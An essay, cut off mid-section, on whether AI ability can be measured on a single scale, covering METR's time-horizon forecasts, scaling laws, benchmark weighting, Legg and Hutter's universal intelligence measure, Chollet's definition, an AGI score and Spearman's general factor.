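# Whether intelligence fits on one scale, and whether scaling laws hide sudden changes

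## What a forecast of machine ability assumes

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on a graph. Researchers pick a measure of what AI systems can do, plot it against time or the resources used to build them, fit a line to the points, and extend it. The extended line is meaningful only if the vertical axis measures a single quantity, which one system can have more of than another, and if the rule that fit the old points also fits the new ones. Psychologists have argued about a version of the first assumption since the early twentieth century, in debates over intelligence tests. The second assumption raises the general problem of inferring the future from the past. This problem takes an unusual form in machine learning, because some trends are very smooth while some of the abilities underlying them seem to appear suddenly.

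### A forecast and its arithmetic

The best-known graph of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tried to express AI ability in human working time. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a financial testing tool to run about thirty times faster takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, and each AI system then tried every task about eight times.

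For each system the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and h and β are estimated by the fit. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system has a 50% chance of completing. METR calls this the 50% time horizon. It measures difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with later measurements, warns against reading it as how long a system can work alone.

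GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. On a logarithmic axis, the horizons fall near a straight line against release date, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues extended that line to estimate that a one-month horizon, meaning 167 working hours, would arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2031, with mid-2029 as the central estimate. Starting from o3's 110 minutes, reaching 167 hours takes about a 91-fold increase, or six and a half doublings. At 207 days each, those take 3.7 years, which gives a date around the end of 2028. The central estimate is some months later because o3's horizon was above the line.

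The published range covers noise in the tasks, the runs and the choice of models, but not the two assumptions, which the researchers say account for most of their uncertainty.

The forecast's axis measures tasks by how long they take a person, which depends on who the person is. On a small set of fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Success rates also vary by type of work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on the company's own use of AI agents, the agents' success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models. METR added more open-ended work to its tests in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one new task was to design an evaluation that METR could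 use, and METR's staff found none of the AI designs useful.

A constant error would do the forecast little harm. If real work is ten times harder than the test tasks, the date slips by 3.3 doublings, which is less than two years. A widening gap would do more harm, and the evidence on whether the gap is widening conflicts. Kwa and colleagues found lower success on "messier" tasks but a similar rate of improvement. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, examines everyday research inside two AI companies. It reports that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after Naam's adjustment) and nine minutes at Google. Extending the benchmark trend gives lengths 33 and 41 times greater, and the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicts. Some of the difference in length probably comes from the 80% bar. OpenAI estimates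 that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, so at a 50% bar the horizon there is already a matter of hours.

The forecast also assumes that growth stays exponential. METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and a hyperbola on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It did not adopt an S-curve, because the data showed no slowing and because the left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling. That is a good reason not to fit an S-curve, but it is not evidence that there is no ceiling. In *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic lists such a levelling-off among its possible futures, though it thinks it unlikely. So far, progress has been faster than the original line predicted. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at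 roughly four months, and at that pace the six and a half doublings take 26 months and end in mid-2027.

### Models, loss and power laws

The systems on METR's graph are language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece, which is a word or part of one. It writes by choosing a likely piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large model. During training, developers run the model on a huge body of text, called the training data, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Developers then usually train the model further on tasks such as programming and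 connect it to software tools, which enables it to do work such as fixing bugs.

Either loss or a benchmark score can describe the result. Loss is the average penalty for a model's prediction errors on text it has not seen, so lower is better. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct piece of text, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50%, 2.3 for 10% and 4.6 for 1%. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Loss averages over all the text, important or trivial, whereas a benchmark score counts only whether the system did the task.

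Loss often falls with training compute roughly as a power law, y = a·x^(−b). Taking logarithms gives log y = log a − b·log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope −b when both axes are logarithmic, meaning that equal distances along them represent equal multiplications. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11%. On ordinary axes, the same curve drops steeply and then keeps flattening. METR's graph also shows a straight line, but only its vertical axis is logarithmic and its dates are evenly spaced, so the line represents exponential growth rather than the steeply diminishing returns of the power law.

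Scaling laws and time trends also describe different relationships. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its size, its training data or its compute. A time trend is a curve of some measure against the calendar date. The time trend depends on the amount of resources developers buy each year, how much their methods improve, and what a given amount of resources yields. A scaling law describes only the last of these. If developers run short of money, the time trend can flatten even though the scaling law still holds exactly. A better method can also keep the time trend going after an old scaling law is no longer a useful guide.

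A dispute from November 2026 shows how hard these causes are to separate. METR spent 11 weeks examining data at Anthropic and concluded, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, that the company's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam summarises, find instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Outsiders can hardly judge who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The curve of capability against date fits both explanations, but they lead to different forecasts.

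### Rankings and rulers

Plotting ability on an axis requires an order. In a total order, any two items are comparable, meaning that one ranks above the other or they tie. Finishing positions in a race form a total order. In a partial order, some pairs have no ranking because each item is ahead on something. For example, one athlete may be faster over 100 metres and another better at the high jump. If "better athlete" means at least as good at everything, neither is better. Giving each athlete a single score would still rank them, but someone has to decide how many centimetres of jump count as much as a tenth of a second.

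The writer Kevin Kelly's objection to talk of machines "smarter than humans" is of this kind. It also separates two camps in AI research that *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes. Realists hold that intelligence is one universal capacity, measurable across all systems. Pluralists hold that it consists of many capacities, each tied to a context, which no single measure can capture. Realists interpret a scaling law as convergence on general intelligence, while pluralists interpret the same law as improvement at particular benchmarks, so more points on the curve are unlikely to change either view.

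An order still gives much less information than a ruler. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, published by the psychologist S. S. Stevens in 1946, classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. An ordinal scale shows which of two things has more, but not how much more. Race positions are ordinal, since the gap between first and second may be a hundredth of a second and the gap between second and third a minute. Replacing the numbers with any others in the same order loses no information. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. Equal steps stay equal if we multiply every number by a positive constant and add another constant, as we do to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale also has a true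 zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero. On it, 10°C and 20°C are about 283 and 293, so 20°C is only about 3.5% hotter than 10°C, not twice as hot.

Forecasts need more than a ranking of systems by ability. The claim that progress is speeding up compares the sizes of different steps, which requires an interval scale, and the claim that ability doubles every seven months requires a ratio scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* illustrates the problem with two graphs of the same period of AI progress. METR's time horizon grows exponentially, while the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score estimated from many benchmarks, rises in a fairly straight line. Stretching the vertical axis of either graph unevenly would nearly produce the other.

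Minutes form a ratio scale, but they measure human time, while the forecast is about the ability of machines. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, but rises steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

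### Three meanings of "discontinuity"

People who doubt that a trend will continue often say that progress may be discontinuous. The word covers three different events.

The simplest kind of sudden change is a jump in value, where the curve goes from one level to another with nothing in between. Because AI systems appear one at a time, a graph of them consists of separate points, so in practice a "jump" means a step much larger than the trend predicts for the interval. Such steps are hard to tell from noise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon of 12 hours was twice that of the previous leader, a model only two months older. A four-month doubling time would have given a factor of about 1.4. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, which included the older model's estimate.

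A change of slope, or break, has less effect than a sudden jump at first but can matter more later. The shortening of METR's doubling time from seven months to four is a break, if it is real, and it moved the forecast date for month-long tasks about a year and a half earlier.

The third event is a finite-time singularity, in which a formula goes to infinity at a finite date. The hyperbola y = c/(T − t) does this at t = T, because each doubling of y takes half the time remaining until T. If T is eight years away, the first doubling takes four years, the second two and the third one, so infinitely many doublings fit inside the eight years. Exponential growth never reaches infinity at a finite date, because its doubling time is constant. An infinite value need not mean an infinite amount of anything. Kwa and colleagues remark that a future general AI could technically have an infinite time horizon,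 which would mean only that its success rate stayed above one half however long the task.

The kind of scale affects which of these events a graph can show. Stretching an axis smoothly changes the size of a jump but cannot remove it. However, a change of axis can remove a gradual acceleration or the infinity. Plotting −1/y instead of y turns the hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero at T.

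### Two separate objections

One objection to forecasting machine ability by extending a line on a graph is that abilities do not combine into one measurable amount of intelligence, so the line does not measure a definite quantity. Another is that a trend that has held so far can still contain or precede a jump, a break or runaway growth, so its past fit does not justify the forecast.

A better index of AI ability would not show that its trend will last. Temperature and volume both have excellent ratio scales, yet a gram of water at normal pressure swells about 1,600-fold when it boils, which nobody would predict by extrapolating from its volume between 20 and 90 degrees. Nor would a trend that lasted another ten years show that the index measures intelligence. If we add a child's height in centimetres to the number of words the child knows, the total rises smoothly for years and next year's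 figure can be forecast tolerably well. But the total measures nothing, because switching from centimetres to millimetres can change which of two children scores higher.

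## Ranking systems that are good at different things

Anyone who combines benchmark scores has to decide how many points on one test make up for a point lost on another, even though the scores usually run from 0 to 100 and so seem to share a unit. This is a milder version of the problem with adding a child's height to the number of words the child knows.

Suppose system A scores 90 on a programming test and 40 on a test of reading charts, while system B scores 60 and 65. With equal weights, A leads by 65 to 62.5. With a weight of 0.4 on programming and 0.6 on charts, B leads by 63 to 60. B leads whenever the weight on programming is below 5/11, or about 45%. Equal weights don't settle the order either, because averaging is only one way to combine two scores. If most jobs need both skills and a weakness in either spoils the result, it makes more sense to multiply the scores and take the square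 root, which puts B ahead by about 62 to 60.

Suppose a system C scores 95 and 70. C beats A on both tests, which mathematicians call dominance, so it outranks A under any positive weights and under any other formula that rises with each score. The size of its lead still depends on the weights, from about 5 points if programming counts for nearly everything to about 30 if charts do.

Real models often resemble A and B. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared language models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with their rankings on LMArena, which are based on human preference. Models that scored higher on the puzzles did not necessarily rank higher on LMArena.

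### The case against a ladder

Kevin Kelly's essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) criticizes a chart in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The chart puts intelligence on one line, with a small animal near the bottom, a genius higher up and room for machines beyond. Kelly says this treats intelligence like loudness. He argues that if the line existed, zoologists could place animals as different as a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla on it, but they have no measurement for doing so. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is far better than people at arithmetic.

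Kelly concludes from this that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept and that no single machine will do everything people do better than they do it. These conclusions are hard to reconcile. If it makes sense to deny that a machine will beat us at everything, it also makes sense to assert it, and a machine that beat us at everything could fairly be called smarter. The second conclusion rests on an engineering maxim that no design can be best on every dimension at once, because improving one thing makes another worse. That trade-off applies on a fixed budget, but AI developers have spent more on each generation of models, and with a larger budget a new model can improve at everything.

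Bostrom is also more careful in his text than in his chart. He wrote that the best AI of 2014 was "far below the human baseline on any reasonable metric" of general ability, so the weight given to each ability made no difference to that comparison. He then described a machine reaching rough parity with a person, later with the whole of humanity, and finally going far beyond both. The weights matter in the middle, when the machine is ahead on some things and behind on others. The chart may therefore describe the two ends quite well but the middle, where AI is now, poorly.

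Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) state the objection most carefully, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and there is no neutral way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count. Someone could choose a taxonomy and weights, test a system on everything, and score its intelligence at 3.56, but someone else could use an equally plausible model and get a very different number. Restricting the list to what humans do well would narrow the choice, but they think this favours our own species. People cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nobody counts this against our general intelligence.

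They call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses combine differently than they do in people. An image classifier may recognise objects under a huge range of conditions yet mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. On a single scale, an error that no child would make suggests that the system is well below a child, but if intelligence has many dimensions, the error shows only a blind spot, as optical illusions do in people. The same reasoning counts against enthusiasts, because a high IQ test score may go along with wider abilities in people but need not in a machine.

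The argument from arbitrary weights is convincing about the number 3.56, but it does not make every ranking arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". That comparison covers many abilities, and it holds despite disagreement over the weights because nearly all plausible weightings give the same result. They have shown that intelligence gives a partial order, which leaves some pairs of systems unranked. How many pairs is an empirical question, and the answer depends largely on how strongly different abilities are correlated. If ten abilities varied independently, one of two systems would lead on all ten in only one comparison out of 512, on average.

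Some pluralists about intelligence would reject even a partial order, because they deny that all intelligent systems approximate a single underlying process by which they could be ranked. Oldenburg and colleagues give the example of the desert ant, which finds its way home over featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This method would fail in a forest, and a method based on landmarks would be useless in the desert. A realist replies that both methods solve the same abstract problem of planning a path under uncertainty. A pluralist answers that human observers impose the description "path planning" on the ant, and that different creatures in different surroundings have different problems.

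Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this position. If every strategy that keeps a species alive counts as intelligent in its own niche, the word no longer distinguishes anything. The dispute also matters less for AI than for ants, because people choose the tasks for AI. A program repair can be judged by the same standard whether a person or a machine wrote it, so someone who believes that human and machine minds have nothing in common can still find out which of them fixes more bugs.

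### Being ahead on everything, or on enough

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Playing centre field in baseball takes many skills, including running, throwing and accurate hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at each of these skills, and therefore far better at the position. Intelligence could also have many dimensions, and a machine could still be more intelligent than a person by being ahead on all of them.

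One reader of the post objected that we can list the skills of a centre fielder but not the skills that make up intelligence. A machine could therefore dominate people on every test anyone has thought of and still be behind on something nobody tested. The same is true of baseball, though, where a scout might have forgotten some minor skill. A longer list makes total dominance harder to prove, since the machine could fall behind on any added test, but it gives no particular reason to expect an important exception.

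*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a joke paper released on 1 April 2017, offers seven proofs that no machine can be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning. It could refer to height, weight, volume or perhaps the logarithm of girth times the square of height, so any future machine will surely be larger than us on some metrics and smaller on others. This argument has the same structure as Kelly's, and its conclusion is absurd, since a container ship is larger than a person. The existence of many metrics is therefore not enough to make "larger" or "smarter" meaningless.

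The parody leaves open whether AI compares to a person as a ship does or as a wire does. A ship exceeds a person in length, breadth, height and weight. A long, thin wire may exceed a person only in length, and asking whether it is larger than the person is a bad question. In a footnote, Garfinkel and colleagues allow that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions", which mocks the way people dismiss AI systems with one superhuman skill. But someone who believes in many kinds of intelligence can accept the parody and still hold that AI will remain more like the wire than the ship. Settling that would require measurements of AI systems rather than reflection on the word "larger".

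Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity, agree that intelligence is not one quantity. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that the same is true of animal intelligence, yet humans are far ahead of chimpanzees. They add that limits and bottlenecks in machine intelligence would not have to fall near the human level.

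The comparison between humans and chimpanzees does not depend on humans being better at everything, and it would be weaker if it did. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, an essay that borrows the supersized-machines joke, allows that chimpanzees may be better than adult humans at some specific things. But humans can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive because humans let them. The essay compares what the two species can bring about, and chimpanzees' advantages do not make up for humans' lead in the abilities that decide who controls a forest.

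This is a strong reply to the claim that many dimensions make superhuman AI impossible or harmless, but it is hard to use for forecasting. We know which abilities were decisive between humans and chimpanzees because we have seen the result, while for AI someone has to name the decisive abilities in advance. A reader of the AGI Friday essay similarly expected that even very capable systems would keep doing some things remarkably badly, and that these weaknesses would interfere with their larger projects. He thought a catastrophe would still be possible but would look stranger than most people imagine.

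### Weights from a theory of intelligence

A theory that supplied the right weights would answer the charge of arbitrariness directly. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn each part of it into mathematics. An agent, written π, is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, written μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Chess is an environment that pays for winning. The intelligence of the agent is then

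Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ in E

V(μ, π) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so that no single environment can dominate the score. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. This set is infinite, so the weights cannot all be equal, or their sum would be infinite.

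Each environment μ is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. *Universal Intelligence* justifies this by Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, the expected answer on an intelligence test after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which would be marked wrong. Weighting simple environments heavily rewards agents that, on average, make the same guesses as the test-setter.

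Some of the resulting rankings are sensible. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, which needs a fairly long description. A crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, scores higher because it learns simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and how well it fits the evidence so far, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

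Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test. Approximations might solve that problem, but the choice of weights raises a deeper one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by success across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Occam's razor is a rule about what to believe, and Legg and Hutter also use it to decide how much each success should count. A trivial game of alternating between two buttons has a much shorter description than medicine, so their formula gives it far more weight.

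The length of a description also depends on the language. In most programming languages the rules of chess take many lines, but in a language with a built-in chess command they take one word. The formula therefore needs a chosen language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Changing it alters K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, and they expect this to be small for reasonable machines. A fixed amount hardly matters when comparing long descriptions, but here K is in an exponent, so a shift of 20 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million.

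*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can distort the scores. Suppose an agent always presses the same button, and an environment gives full reward as long as the agent presses that button but no reward ever again once it presses another. On some reference machine, this environment has an extremely short program and therefore nearly all the weight. The button-presser then scores close to the maximum, and any agent that begins with a different button scores close to zero. Leike and Hutter use a subtler environment, which imitates the ordinary mixture of possible worlds until the agent departs from a chosen policy. They prove that a suitable machine can bring any computable agent as close as we like to the highest score, while AIXI, the best agent on the original machine, falls as close as we like to the lowest.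 They call the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

Defenders can't yet dismiss such a machine by saying that nobody would choose it, because there is no agreed test of which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter call one of their own constructions unnatural, but they report that attempts to find a test have failed so far. Until someone finds one, the formula gives a separate ranking for each reference machine. Choosing a language is as arbitrary as choosing weights and no easier, and the choice is harder to notice.

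A result in the same paper bears on Felten's reply. Leike and Hutter show that, across all computable environments, every agent is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent dominates it by doing at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. This is because whenever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards one agent's choice and punishes the other's. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start with no knowledge of roads, even though AIXI would do better than Google's driving system at nearly everything else. One agent can dominate another only if we exclude most conceivable environments, including those that reward foolishness. Ordinary life excludes most of them, which is why the baseball example works. But any claim that one mind beats another at everything still assumes a limited set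 of environments.

### Learning fast and working widely

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, objected to measuring intelligence by skill. A developer can make a system skilled at almost any task by supplying enough practice or built-in knowledge, so the skill reflects the developer's effort. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) expresses it as the speed of gaining skill divided by the experience and prior knowledge required. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

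Unlike benchmark averages, the definition separates learning from cramming. It still does not produce a single ranking, because it needs a scope of tasks, and a system may learn languages quickly and games slowly. Chollet accepts that intelligence is always relative to a scope. He recommends the human one, so that tests assume only the basic knowledge people share. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object that this builds in a human point of view, but Chollet at least makes the choice openly.

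His measure can also be misleading when forecasting what AI will be able to do. A model that needed ten thousand times as much text as a person to learn chemistry is an inefficient learner, but it may still be the better chemist. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Efficiency matters for judging whether a system will cope with unfamiliar work, but someone worried about what it could do tomorrow should care about skill.

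Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as the range of tasks on which a model performs reliably, and their basic measure is the model's expected score on a task drawn at random from a distribution Q. Q sets the weight of each task, and for some purposes it has an obvious source. A hospital choosing a model for its paperwork can base Q on last year's paperwork, and the resulting ranking will be right for that hospital. There is no comparable record of the tasks that all of humanity will want done, let alone those a machine might set itself.

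They also warn that two models with the same average can differ in an important way, with one failing only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. So they add a measure of generality, which is higher when a model's successes cluster more tightly along a scale of difficulty. This measure describes the shape of a model's profile but cannot rank models by ability. If one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and another solves every task up to difficulty 10, the stronger model's successes are more spread out, so its generality is about 32 times lower under their formula.

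### An equal-weight score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most prominent recent attempt to reduce an AI system's abilities to a single number. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The score covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, and is based on adapted versions of the tests that psychologists use for each. Every ability counts for 10% of the total, though the paper does not claim that these are the true weights, and a score of 100% means AGI. The paper tests two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

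| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and ties on the other three, so any positive weighting of these scores ranks it higher. Objections to weighting the abilities equally therefore give no reason to doubt the order.

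The amount of progress, however, depends on how we weight the abilities. If we give general knowledge, speed and the two kinds of long-term memory 20% each, and divide the remaining 20% equally among the other six abilities, the scores become 34 and 46, a gain of 12 points. If we instead give reasoning, vision and hearing 25% each and let the other seven abilities share the rest, the scores are about 10 and 57, a gain of 47 points. A forecaster who extrapolated these gains at a constant rate would put AGI more than four times as many years away with the first set of weights as with the second, using the same test results.

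Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting is one of many possible and that the total could mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on storing new memories, which would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which is a reason not to add the scores at all. If we multiplied the ten scores, as we did for A and B, both models they tested would get zero, because neither could store new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines the source of the score's authority. Psychologists developed the theory of human abilities independently of any argument about AI, but the adaptation of the tests to machines and the choice of weights came later, and whoever makes those choices should disclose them. We also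 don't know whether a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person.

Whether a system scores 100% doesn't depend on the weights, as long as they are all positive, because the system needs full marks on every ability. So the paper's definition of AGI depends on the list of abilities and the pass marks. The weights affect only the percentages below 100, which people quote as a measure of how far systems are from AGI.

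### What claims about superhuman AI require

Many warnings about AI concern particular abilities and don't require a general scale of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of system that could arrive before or after AGI, including an AI that can engineer a pandemic virus and one that can carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids. An AI that can shut down a power grid is dangerous even if it cannot count the people in a photograph. Similarly, an employer considering replacing a translator with AI needs to compare only the quality and cost of the translations.

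Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect far ahead of people in nearly every domain that matters. Applying this definition requires a list of domains, but no weights for them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently from brains. If they are right, machines may never strictly dominate humans. But "nearly every" allows for exceptions, and chimpanzees also have some advantages over humans. It matters more whether people could use their remaining advantages to stop or correct the machine, which depends on what those advantages are.

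The date of "human-level AI" depends on how skills are weighted, unless it means the date when the last human advantage disappears. Suppose machines pass people at programming in one year and at managing a large organisation nine years later, and never fall back. If both skills have positive weight, the date of overall parity can fall anywhere in those nine years, but not outside them. Felten concluded in his reply to Kelly that machines will overtake us gradually, on one dimension after another. Forecasters may therefore agree on how every machine will perform on every test and still disagree about the date because they weight the skills differently.

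Claims about distance require an interval scale, which no argument from dominance can provide. AGI Friday set out to defend the argument that the whole range of human intelligence, from the village idiot to Einstein, is a narrow band of possible intelligence, so AI might pass through it before anyone noticed. Calling the band narrow is a claim about distance because it compares one stretch of the scale with another. The claim can be restated for a single task, such as chess or proving theorems. It may then be true of some tasks and false of others, so the time AI takes to cross the human range has to be measured for each.

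The idea of an intelligence explosion mixes the two kinds of claim. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than we can, and those could design better ones still. For the first step, the machine only needs to be better than us at designing AI. The explosion itself is a claim about speed, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that an exponential curve needs a quantity on its vertical axis.

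However, that quantity need not be general intelligence. Suppose that better programming speeds up the improvement of research judgement, and vice versa. If programming skill p grows at a rate a·j and judgement j grows at a rate b·p, with a and b constant, both eventually grow exponentially at the rate √(ab). This result doesn't require combining the two skills into one score. The model still requires a meaningful scale for each skill, and it assumes that a and b stay constant as the research gets harder. Those assumptions could fail even if everyone agreed on how to measure intelligence.

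## The general factor in human test scores

People's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Someone who does better than average on a vocabulary test, for example, will probably also do better than average at imagining how a shape looks when rotated. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. If abilities varied independently, we could hardly ever rank two minds without choosing how much weight to give each ability.

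Positive correlations between tests make it much more likely that one person outscores another on every test. Suppose ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5 and the scores follow bell curves. If two people are picked at random, one of them leads on all ten tests 18% of the time (2 in 11), compared with 1 in 512 if the tests were independent. In the other 82% of pairs, each person leads on at least one test, so neither ranks strictly above the other.

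### Spearman's table

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, studied 33 boys at a preparatory school. He had their examination results in four subjects, a test of how small a difference in pitch they could hear, and a ranking of musical ability for the 22 who took music lessons. He found these correlations:

| | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
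|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, with an average of 0.61, and they mostly shrink towards the right and bottom of the table. Spearman proposed that each subject depends partly on one factor common to all of them and partly on something specific to itself. If a subject's loading is its correlation with the common factor, the correlation between any two subjects should equal the product of their loadings. We can check this by multiplying pairs of correlations that involve the same four subjects, since the products should be equal. Classics–English times maths–music is 0.398, classics–music times English–maths is 0.403, and classics–maths times English–music is 0.357. The third product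 is lower, but it is a reasonable match for such a small sample.

After correcting for measurement error, Spearman estimated that the common factor accounted for 99% of the variation in classics but only 49% in music. The corrections were rough, and some corrected correlations came out slightly above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. He provisionally named the factor "General Intelligence", and psychologists now call it g. He was more cautious when he stated his law, which referred to a "fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The main dispute about g is still whether it is one thing or a group of things.

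### How to extract one number

To combine several tests, statisticians first rescale each one so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then find the weighted sum with the largest variance across people, which is called the first principal component. They require the squares of the weights to add up to 1, because otherwise they could always increase the variance by using larger weights.

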